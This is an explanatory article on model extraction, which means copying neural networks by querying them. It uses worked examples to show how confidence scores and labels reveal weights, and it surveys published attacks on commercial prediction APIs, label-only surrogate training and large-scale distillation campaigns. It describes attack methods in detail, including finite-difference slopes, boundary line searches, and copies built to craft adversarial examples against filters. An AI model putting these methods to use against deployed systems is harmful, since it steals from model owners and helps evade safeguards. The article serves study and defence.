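# Copying neural networks through queries: how much their outputs reveal

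## What does it mean to copy a network by querying it?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers. The person copying the model, called the target, can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside it. A query is one input together with its answer, and the query budget is the number of queries an extraction uses or may use. This situation is common because companies offer image classifiers and language models through an API, an interface that other programs call over the internet, and keep the models on their own servers.

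One can copy a network from its answers to queries either by training a new network on those answers or by treating the original network's parameters as unknowns and solving for them. How well either method works depends on how much of the network's computation the interface exposes and on what counts as a copy.

### From an input to a label

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output might be one number for each kind of object the picture could show. To compute the output, the network alternates between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights A and adds a vector of biases b, giving Ax + b. A fixed nonlinear function, the activation, is then applied to each entry of the result. In nearly all the work on exact copying, the activation is the rectified linear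 unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry, together with its row of weights, its bias and its activation, is called a neuron.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) distinguish a network's architecture from its parameters. The architecture is the number and sizes of the layers and any constraints on the weights, while the parameters are the weights and biases that training produces. They write an architecture as a string of sizes, so a 784-128-1 network takes 784 inputs, has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns a single number. These networks are fully connected, which means every neuron reads every entry of the previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture, but a convolution is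 still multiplication by a matrix, one with many zeros and repeated entries.

A 2-2-3 network is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose its three classes are cat, dog and fox, and the input is (1, 2). The first hidden neuron has weights (2, −1) and bias 1, so its pre-activation (the value before activation) is 2·1 − 1·2 + 1 = 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1. The second has weights (1, −1) and bias 0, so its pre-activation is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If we call these two results h₁ and h₂, the output layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ for cat, h₁ + 3h₂ for dog and −h₁ + h₂ + 1 for fox. The resulting raw outputs, called logits, are 2, 1 and 0.

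Most classifiers then convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These are the classifier's confidence scores, and the label is the class with the highest score, here "cat".

Each conversion discards information. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Converting to a label discards far more, since every set of logits in which cat is highest gives the same label.

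ReLU also makes the whole network piecewise linear. As long as no neuron's pre-activation changes sign, the network is one linear formula. Its slope changes only at inputs where some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, which the literature calls critical points. Methods that solve for weights depend on finding these points.

### What an interface may return

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted interfaces into five levels by what they return. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, number the same levels S1 to S5. For the input above, the answers would be these:

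| Level | What the answer contains | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | top label | cat |
| S2 | top label and its score | cat 0.665 |
| S3 | the k highest labels and scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.665, dog 0.245 |
| S4 | all labels and scores | cat 0.665, dog 0.245, fox 0.090 |
| S5 | logits | cat 2, dog 1, fox 0 |

S1 is label-only access, S2 to S4 are forms of score access, and S5, when the logits come at high precision, is raw-output access. A label carries at most one bit with two classes and at most 3.3 bits with ten, while ten logits stored as 64-bit numbers occupy 640 bits, though not all of those are informative. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare the setting to code-breaking. The raw output corresponds to a complete ciphertext, and the four weaker kinds of answer reveal only properties of that ciphertext.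 In a network with a single output, for instance, the label shows only whether that output is above zero.

"Hard-label" means label-only access in every field, but the meaning of "soft-label" varies. In cryptography it means access to the raw logits, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) follows this usage. In machine learning, a soft label is usually a vector of probabilities. A "soft-label attack" in a cryptography paper may therefore need S5 and fail at S4, where the outputs have been through softmax and perhaps rounding. The S numbers avoid this confusion, and newer papers such as *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still use them to head their results.

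### What counts as a copy

Task accuracy, the least demanding standard, is how often the copy gives the correct answer on inputs typical of the task. The copy doesn't have to reproduce the target's mistakes, so it may well be more accurate than the target. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Functional equivalence requires the copy's outputs to match the target's on every possible input.

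A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the target. Suppose the target and two copies each classify ten photographs as cat or dog. The target mislabels photographs 1 and 2, and copy A mislabels photographs 3 and 4. Both are 80% accurate, but they disagree on four of the ten photographs, so copy A's fidelity is 60%. Copy B mislabels photographs 1 and 2, as the target does, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 100%. A classifier that labelled all ten correctly would be more accurate than the target, but its fidelity would be only 80%.

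High accuracy alone forces some agreement. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs, they are both right, and therefore agree, on at least 80%. So a fidelity of 85% between two such networks is weak evidence that one has captured anything specific to the other.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, and Jagielski and colleagues define it relative to a chosen distribution of inputs. Two networks can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but disagree on random noise, or on pictures altered to cause errors. Only functional equivalence guarantees agreement on every input. Agreement on a test set also does not imply that the copier has found the target's weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) makes that point and its converse, that a collection of accurately recovered weight directions need not form a useful classifier.

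No computation with finite precision can show that two functions match at every real-valued input, so experiments need a weaker standard with explicit tolerances. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov supplied the usual one. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the largest difference in output that still counts as a match, and δ is the share of inputs on which the models may differ by more. If ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outputs must lie within a thousandth of each other on at least 99% of S. Setting δ = 0 turns the statement into a worst-case bound. The choice of S matters as much as the two tolerances. In the experiments, S is the cube in which every input coordinate runs from 0 to 1. For images, this cube includes every possible pattern of pixels, nearly all of which are noise.

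This definition needs adjusting when only labels are available, because labels do not pin down the scale of the output. If a network with one output returns "yes" whenever f(x) > 0, then f and 3f produce identical answers to every query. Chen and colleagues accordingly ask that the copy come within ε of c·f(x) for some fixed constant c > 0. With several classes there is still more slack. Ito and colleagues point out that one can multiply all the logits by a common positive number, or add the same linear function of the input to each of them, without changing a single label. They drop the numerical comparison altogether and call two classifiers ε-functionally equivalent, with respect to a distribution of inputs, if

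Pr[label of f(x) = label of g(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

In this version, ε is the permitted share of disagreements, whereas earlier it was a tolerance on the size of the output. Despite its name, this version is the fidelity standard with a threshold, so the strength of a claim that meets it depends on the input distribution used.

### Why the weights never come back exactly

Even perfect knowledge of a network's outputs leaves its weights partly undetermined, because different weights can compute the same function.

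One reason queries cannot determine a network's exact weights is that the neurons in a hidden layer can be put in any order. If two neurons swap places, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order. A layer of 128 neurons has more than 10²¹⁵ such arrangements, and all of them give the same output for any query.

The other way to change the weights without changing the outputs is to rescale a neuron. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the outputs the same. In the 2-2-3 network, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and bias to (4, −2) and 2 raises its value from 1 to 2, and halving its outgoing weights brings the logits back to 2, 1 and 0.

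The cancellation fails when the factor is negative. Multiplying the same neuron's weights and bias by −1 makes its pre-activation −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so no change to the outgoing weights can restore its contribution at this input. The neuron is now active on the wrong side of its critical points. The literature calls a neuron's weight vector, known up to an unspecified nonzero factor, its signature. To copy the neuron, one needs its signature and the sign of that factor, but not the factor's size. Finding the sign has turned out to be a separate problem from finding the signature, and often a harder one.

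Jagielski and colleagues conclude that exact extraction, meaning recovery of identical weights, is impossible for ReLU networks. For example, adding a neuron that never activates doesn't change the outputs. Queries can at best identify the family of networks that compute the same function as the target, and any member of that family will do. Most of the parameters still have to be recovered. Chen and colleagues count one fewer unknown per neuron because of rescaling, so a network with 100,480 parameters and 128 neurons still has 100,352 unknowns. To compare a recovered network with the original, researchers fix the free choices by convention. Ito and colleagues scale every hidden neuron's weight vector to length one and adjust the next layer to compensate.

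### Who wants a copy

The most obvious motive for copying a network is to save money. Building a good one takes training data, many trial runs to settle its configuration and a final training run, and someone who copies it can skip much of that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three other AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them to improve their own models. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Anthropic also describes it as legitimate and routine when developers make smaller versions of their own systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimated, from what it called early evidence, that new countermeasures had cut the harvested data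 by around 90 to 99%. People who run such campaigns want the model's capability, which is closest to the task-accuracy standard, and do not need its weights.

Other copiers want to reproduce the target's mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance, in which the copy is preparation for a further attack. An attacker trying to get past a spam filter can use the weights of a faithful copy to find messages that it misclassifies, without querying the filter again, and then send those messages to the real filter. A copy can also help an attacker work out whether a given person's record was in the target's training data. Both uses require fidelity, because an error that only the copy makes doesn't help the attacker against the target.

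A functionally equivalent copy would also let an outside researcher examine the internals of a network that its owner keeps closed. Copying is less clearly useful for auditing, because auditors can query a model from outside, for example to check whether it treats different groups fairly, without rebuilding it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) presents audit queries from which it is computationally hard, under standard assumptions, to recover the model.

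### From 1991 to the present

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues trace the question to Eric Baum, who in 1991 gave an algorithm for learning a network from the labels of inputs that the learner chooses. His guarantee covered networks of up to four neurons, with preliminary evidence for up to 200. A few years later, Charles Fefferman showed that complete knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) determines its architecture and weights, up to unavoidable symmetries, though his proof gave no practical way to compute them. Being able to choose the inputs matters. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that when the learner must accept a fixed list of inputs and outputs, deciding whether any network of just three neurons fits the list is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable in general.

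The modern work began with simpler models. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates functionally equivalent extraction to 2016 for logistic regression and to 2020 for ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers. Also in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated extraction as a cryptanalysis problem and extended it to deeper networks. Ciphers and neural networks both alternate linear steps that contain secrets with nonlinear steps that are publicly known, and an attacker tries to infer the secrets by choosing inputs. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and since nobody designs neural networks to withstand them, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov think it would be surprising if they did.

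That attack needed raw outputs, and Chen and colleagues report that the papers on the leading attacks up to early 2024 all treated label-only answers as a defence. Chen and colleagues then showed that labels could be enough in principle, though the computation required grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced that growth to polynomial. Almost every attack before 2026 also assumed that the attacker knew the target's architecture, though outsiders can seldom expect to. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, used raw outputs to recover the depth and layer sizes of fully connected ReLU networks along with their weights. Liu and colleagues recovered the layout of convolutional layers, both from raw outputs and from labels.

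## Why does a confidence score reveal more than a label?

A label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Confidence scores for the same classes contain K − 1 independent real numbers (the last follows because the scores add up to 1), and each number can carry as much information as its precision allows. If the copier knows the form of the model, each number also gives an equation in the unknown weights. A label gives only inequalities, because it shows only that one class scored higher than the others.

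### Counting the bits in an answer

If the target could be any one of N networks, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* measures the uncertainty about it as log₂ N bits. Every answer rules out some of the candidates. In the paper's worked example, an audit removes about 5.64 bits, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 50.

The same bookkeeping gives a minimum number of queries. A copier who sends q queries and gets labels back can receive at most K^q different sequences of answers, even if each query depends on the answers before it. Each sequence leads to one final guess, so the copier cannot tell more than K^q networks apart. Singling out one network among N therefore requires

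q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ K.

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in their 2020 attack had 100,480 parameters. Imagine a ten-class network of that size (theirs had a single output) and a copier who wants every parameter to 20 bits, or about one part in a million. That makes 100,480 × 20 = 2,009,600 bits, and dividing by 3.32 gives a minimum of about 605,000 labels. Scores lower the minimum considerably:

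| Answer to each query | Most bits it can carry | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label, ten classes | 3.3 | 605,000 |
| Ten scores, two decimals | 42 | 48,000 |
| Ten scores, 64-bit numbers | 576 | 3,500 |

Ten two-decimal scores can add up to 1 in roughly four trillion ways, which gives the 42 bits. N is a little smaller than this calculation assumes, because neurons can be reordered and rescaled without changing the outputs, but with 128 hidden neurons the difference is only about 3,300 bits, or 1,000 labels.

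A copier usually needs far more queries than the minimum. A label carries its full 3.3 bits only if the copier considered all ten classes equally likely beforehand. With two classes, a label the copier could already predict with 99% confidence carries just 0.08 bits. To learn at the full rate, the copier has to keep finding inputs whose labels are still completely uncertain. Choosing queries well can be computationally hard, as it is for the audit queries in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*.

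Much of the information in a detailed answer can also go unused. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries (2^21.5), each returning a 64-bit number, to recover every weight to within 2^−29.4. Counting that precision as 29 bits per parameter, they gained about one bit of information about the weights per query. The bound applies only to recovering the weights, so a copier who needs only good task accuracy may need much less information.

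### Solving a model with three queries

Counting shows how much an answer could reveal. The algebra of a very small model shows how a copier gets it out. A logistic regression is a network with no hidden layer. It computes one logit, z = w·x + b, and converts it to the probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is softmax for two classes whose logits are z and 0. It is easy to undo with z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

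Let the target have weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5, and let the copier know only that it is a logistic regression with two inputs. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Score | Logit | Score to two decimals | Logit from rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

At (0, 0) the weights are multiplied by zero, so the logit is the bias, 0.5. At (1, 0) the logit is 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. At (0, 1) the logit is −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries determine them as long as no equation follows from the others. None of the queries depends on an earlier answer, so the copier can send them all in one batch.

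If the scores have only two decimals, the same arithmetic gives w ≈ (1.95, −0.98) and b ≈ 0.49. These values are all too small by nearly the same factor, which barely changes the decision boundary. The target's boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy's is x₂ = 1.99x₁ + 0.50, so the two assign the same label to almost every nearby input, although the copy's probabilities are slightly off.

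Rounding distorts the logit most when the score is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.005 in the score shifts the logit by about 0.02 when the score is 0.5, but by about 0.5 when it is 0.99. From a score that rounds to 1.00, the copier learns only that the logit is at least 5.3. The copier can reduce the error by choosing inputs with scores near 0.5 and by sending more than d + 1 of them, so that the rounding errors partly cancel in a least-squares fit. Repeating the same query doesn't help, because the answer is rounded the same way each time.

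A copier can also recover the weights by training on the probabilities instead of solving for the weights directly. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that, for logistic models without a bias, the training loss on exact probabilities has its global minimum at the true weights when there are more inputs than weights and the inputs span every direction.

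Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested how much a model's confidence scores reveal when its training labels follow no pattern. They drew random inputs with 1,600 coordinates, assigned each to one of two classes at random, and trained a logistic regression, the teacher, to memorise the labels. A second model, the student, received the teacher's logits for 80% of those inputs. Once the student had about 1,610 inputs, roughly one per unknown weight, it recovered the teacher's weights and gave the memorised label for at least 99% of the inputs it had never seen. Because the labels were assigned at random, the labels of the 80% carry no information about those of the other 20%, so the student could only have learned the latter through the teacher's weights.

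### The same model from labels alone

A copier who sees only labels can still find the small model's decision boundary. The label at (0, 0) is "yes" and the label at (0, 3) is "no", so the boundary crosses the segment between them. The midpoint, (0, 1.5), is a "no", so the crossing is in the lower half. The next midpoint, (0, 0.75), is also a "no", then (0, 0.375) is a "yes", and so on. Each query halves the interval, which gives the copier one more bit of the crossing point's position. After 20 of these queries, the copier knows the crossing is within three millionths of (0, 0.5).

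A similar search along the other axis finds the crossing at (−0.25, 0). The two points determine the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and one known label shows which side is "yes". The copier has now used about 40 queries, compared with three when scores were available, and still doesn't know the scale of the output, which no number of labels can determine. A model with weights (4, −2) and bias 1 has the same boundary as the target and gives the same label everywhere, but its score at (1, 0) is 0.993, whereas the target's is 0.924.

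Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, measured how many labels it takes to copy larger linear classifiers. They ignored scale by fixing the weight vector's length at one, and used an algorithm that chooses each query to shrink the set of weight vectors still consistent with the answers. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs, the algorithm needed 900 labels to bring the copy's weight vector within 10⁻⁴ of the target's. Those queries would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time.

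A direction in 64 dimensions has 63 free coordinates, each needed to about 13.3 bits, which gives a counting bound of about 840 bits. So 900 one-bit answers are close to the minimum for any method. Getting this close requires choosing the inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite standard results showing that a learner restricted to random inputs needs on the order of d/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε, while one that chooses its queries can need only about d·log(1/ε). If the interface had returned the logit itself, 64 queries would have been enough to recover both the direction and the scale.

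Some interfaces return a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would have altered the label. For a linear classifier, one such answer can reveal as much as a whole series of labels. In the small model, the boundary point nearest to (0, 0) is (−0.2, 0.1). The line between these two points is parallel to the weight vector, so a single answer gives both a boundary point and the direction of w, which is everything that labels could reveal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes work that sets upper limits on the number of counterfactual queries needed to copy linear classifiers. If the counterfactuals are robust, meaning they are designed to keep their new label under small disturbances, the copier must also send some ordinary prediction queries.

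### From softmax scores back to logits

With more than two classes, the copier can undo softmax by comparing scores with one another. Every score has the same denominator, so it cancels when one score is divided by another:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the cat, dog and fox example, the scores were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Since ln(0.665/0.245) ≈ 1 and ln(0.665/0.090) ≈ 2, the cat logit is 1 above the dog logit and 2 above the fox logit. Full-precision scores therefore give the logits up to a constant added to all of them, which softmax discards.

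That constant may differ from one input to the next, so it is safest to work with differences, such as cat minus fox. In a ReLU network, these differences are piecewise linear, like the logits. Methods designed for raw outputs can therefore work on them, and an interface that returns all its scores at full precision (S4) reveals nearly as much as one that returns logits (S5). An interface that returns only the top score among many classes (S2) is much less convenient for the copier, because that one number combines all the logits.

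Rounding the scores can remove most of this extra information. If the logits are 20, 10 and 0, the scores are about 0.99995, 0.00005 and 0.000000002. Rounded to two decimals, they become 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00, which reveal no more than a label. Rounded scores therefore reveal less when a classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class than when it spreads the probability more evenly. Behrens and Zdeborová describe the same effect in terms of temperature, a number τ that divides every logit before softmax. As τ approaches zero, the scores turn into labels and their extra information about the teacher disappears. This information also disappears as τ becomes very large, because the scores all approach the same value.

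More classes mean more equations per query. A softmax regression with K classes and d inputs has K(d + 1) parameters, but each full-precision answer supplies K − 1 differences between log-probabilities, each linear in the parameters. So d + 1 answers determine the whole function, whatever the number of classes. When Behrens and Zdeborová varied the number of classes c from 2 to 50, the number of inputs per weight needed to identify the teacher fell in proportion to 1/c. The number of random labels that a model could memorise per weight fell only as 1/log c. One would expect this pattern if a set of scores holds about c numbers and a label holds log c bits.

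### Slopes

A network with hidden layers is no longer one linear formula, so a copier cannot write down its equations and solve them all at once. The copier can still use scores to measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. It queries an input x, queries it again with one coordinate raised by a small amount h, and divides the change in the logit by h. For a linear function, this finite difference equals the weight on that coordinate, as Carlini and colleagues point out. In the logistic example, moving from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) raises the logit from 0.5 to 0.52, a slope of 2. One base query and d shifted ones, one for each coordinate, give the slope in every direction.

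This does not work with labels. Both of those inputs are labelled "yes", so the difference between the answers is zero. Almost any weights would give the same result, because a label changes only when the step crosses a decision boundary.

Finite differences are sensitive to rounding because dividing by h magnifies any error in the answers. With scores rounded to two decimals, the two inputs score 0.62 and 0.63, and the estimated slope is 4.3, more than twice the true value. With five decimals, the error in the slope is at most about 0.004. For a linear model, a longer step easily reduces the error, and a step of length 1 gave 1.95 even with two decimals. In a ReLU network, however, a long step may pass a critical point and mix the slopes on either side of it. The step therefore has to be short, so the answers have to be precise. Carlini and colleagues assume outputs computed with 64-bit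 arithmetic.

### The first attacks on commercial services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the difference between scores and labels on working products. At the time, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, a smaller company that hosted models for its customers, all returned high-precision scores along with their labels. The researchers trained target models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, extracted them through the public interfaces, and reported their results to the affected services. They also ran a larger set of experiments on local copies of the same kinds of model.

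For logistic regression with two classes, they used the method worked through above. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, always one more than the model's number of input features. The copies agreed with their targets on every test example, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

For models with more classes, they used an ordinary training procedure to search for parameters that reproduced the observed scores. For a softmax regression with five classes and 530 parameters, the copy matched the target's label on 99.96% of test inputs after 265 queries, and on all of them after 530. By the log-ratio argument, 106 exact answers would have determined this model, so their procedure was simple but used more queries than necessary.

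A small neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because the search for its weights could get stuck at an imperfect fit. After 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. After 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

Tramèr and colleagues then repeated the work using only labels. For linear classifiers, they tried Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack, which uses line searches to find boundary points, much like the search in the small example. They also trained copies on labels, choosing new queries near the current copy's decision boundary, where its answers were least certain. The table gives the average numbers of queries.

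| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact) | 827 (over 99% agreement); 2,050 by line search |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 (exact) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

Copying a model from labels thus takes between 20 and 100 times as many queries, usually for a slightly worse copy. The line search needs 50 times as many, about what we would expect if it used one query per bit to find each boundary point to nearly the full precision of a 64-bit number. For the neural network, choosing queries near the boundary was hardly better than choosing them at random, so the need for 108,200 queries may be due as much to the attack as to the labels. Later work has found better ways to train copies on both labels and confidence scores.

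For another of their targets, scores revealed more than the same number of labels could have. The target was a softmax regression with 412,160 parameters that recognised the faces of 40 people from images of 10,304 pixels. With 41,216 queries, one for every ten parameters, the copy's probabilities came within about a thousandth of the target's. The same number of labels, each naming one of the 40 people, could carry at most about 219,000 bits, or about half a bit per parameter.

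Copying a digit classifier hosted on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Copying a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries, because Amazon sorted each numerical input into bins. The researchers first had to find the edges of those bins by looking for the points where the output changed. Both copies matched their targets on every tested input.

BigML's models were decision trees, which put an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a final group, or leaf. Every input in the same leaf gets the same score, so Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf rather than as an equation. They varied one feature at a time and noted where the score changed, which meant the input had moved to another leaf. Copying one tree for assessing credit risk took 1,150 queries.

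They also checked how much precision the attacks needed. Rounding the scores of softmax regressions to four or five decimals had no effect, and BigML already returned five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than training on labels. This is unsurprising, since five scores with two decimals can carry about 22 bits, while a five-way label can carry only 2.3. For most of the decision trees, however, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to spoil the attack, because different leaves began to share the same score.

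## How close does a copy trained on the answers come?

Few networks are simple enough to copy by solving a handful of equations, so most copiers train a new network on the target's answers. If they have images much like those in the target's training set, the copy can give the same label as the target on well over 90% of ordinary test images. If they have few suitable images, the copy may match the target on less than a third of the test images, even after 100,000 queries. Even a good copy tends to disagree with its target far more often on inputs that look nothing like ordinary images.

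### The training loop

The copier starts with a small set of inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Send the new inputs to the target and record its answers.
2. Train the copy on all the inputs and answers collected so far.
3. Find or make further inputs whose answers should improve the copy.
4. Return to step 1, unless the query budget has run out.

Training adjusts the copy's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the copy gives a low probability to the target's label. Methods differ mostly in how they find further inputs to query, a problem called active learning. Many look for inputs near the copy's decision boundary, where it gives two labels nearly equal probability. The k-Center method spreads its queries out by repeatedly picking the input farthest from all those already chosen. Other methods search for inputs on which the copy's output differs from the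 target's.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) made new inputs from old ones. Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind trained and hosted for them, and it returned only labels. They couldn't see the target's slopes, so they used the copy's. For each image, they calculated whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the copy's output for the label the target had given, then moved the pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raised it. If two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3 and slopes 1.2 and −0.4, their new values are 0.6 and 0.2. Every image yields one new image per round, so the number of queries doubles each time.

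They ran the loop once starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad and once starting from 150 images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The target's training data also came from MNIST.

| Round | Queries, own digits | Copy's accuracy | Queries, MNIST digits | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 18.70% | 150 | 24.86% |
| 2 | 400 | 29.79% | 600 | 65.38% |
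| 4 | 1,600 | 40.64% | 2,400 | 80.36% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 67.00% | 9,600 | 81.20% |

The target's accuracy was 94.97%, so both copies fell well short. When the researchers queried with random noise instead, the copies failed to learn.

They wanted to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a misclassification, rather than to achieve high accuracy. A copy can be useful for this even if it is a poor replacement for the target. The target also misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with the better copy. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, a copy with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that worked about as well as, or better than, those from copies with 71.42% accuracy.

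Doubling the number of queries every round soon requires a great many of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version that needs fewer. It doubles a set of n inputs for σ rounds and then adds only κ randomly chosen ones per round. After ρ rounds, it has used n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries instead of n·2^ρ. With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, that is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

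### Images from the target's own training set

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorts them by the data available to the copier. The copier may have images from the same distribution as the target's training set, different images of the same kind of thing, unrelated images, or no real images.

Jagielski and colleagues studied a copier with the most favourable data, the target's own training images without their labels. The copier queried the target on only a few of these images but trained the copy on all of them, an approach known as semi-supervised learning. They used MixMatch, a method that predicts labels for the unqueried images and trains on those predictions along with the target's answers. They compared it with ordinary training on the queried images alone. One target recognised house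 numbers (the SVHN dataset) with 97.36% accuracy, and the other sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) with 95.75% accuracy. The table gives each copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Target | Training | 250 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | queried images only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | queried images only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
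| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 queries did without it. But each copy's fidelity is less than one percentage point above its accuracy, which suggests that the copies learned the task more than the target's peculiarities. For example, the CIFAR-10 target was wrong on 4.25% of the test images and its best copy on 6.71%. If they had never been wrong on the same image, they would have disagreed on 10.96% of the images, but they disagreed on 6.01%. Each identical mistake lowers the disagreement by two images, so identical mistakes made up at most about 2.5% of the test set, or under three-fifths of the target's errors.

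The same researchers also copied a much larger network, with 193 million parameters, whose developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images. They queried it with photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and received confidence scores. To judge what the queries were worth, they trained the same architectures on ImageNet's own labels without querying the target at all. These are the results for the larger of their two architectures, counting a prediction as correct if the right class is among the copy's top five:

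| Images used | Labels | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | ImageNet's | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 130,000 | target's | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet's | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 1.3 million | target's | 94.26% | 96.24% |

A network that had never received an answer from the target already had 95.11% fidelity by this measure, and 1.3 million queries added only 1.13 percentage points. Another semi-supervised method also trains the copy to recognise how far an unlabelled picture has been rotated. When the copier used a tenth of the images, this method helped about as much as the queries did. By the stricter measure that counts only the top class, the best of these copies was right on 64.5% of test images, compared with 84.2% for the target.

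### Images from elsewhere

Copiers often cannot get the target's training images. In *INVERSENET* (2021), Gong, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct similar images. They first trained a rough copy on well-spread images from a public collection. They then queried the target with images far from that copy's decision boundary and used the answers to train a second network that turns a label into a typical image of its class. They used varied versions of these typical images for the last 10% of their queries.

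With 10,000 label-only queries, copies made using public images reached a fidelity of 93.2% on MNIST digits, 86.1% on traffic signs and 75.4% on CIFAR-10. The public images were handwritten letters for the digit classifier and ImageNet photographs for the other two. With 30,000 queries, fidelity was 95.4% on both digits and traffic signs but only 78.6% on CIFAR-10. Alibaba's commercial pornography filter returned one of three labels, and a copy made with 5,000 queries agreed with it on 80.53% of test images.

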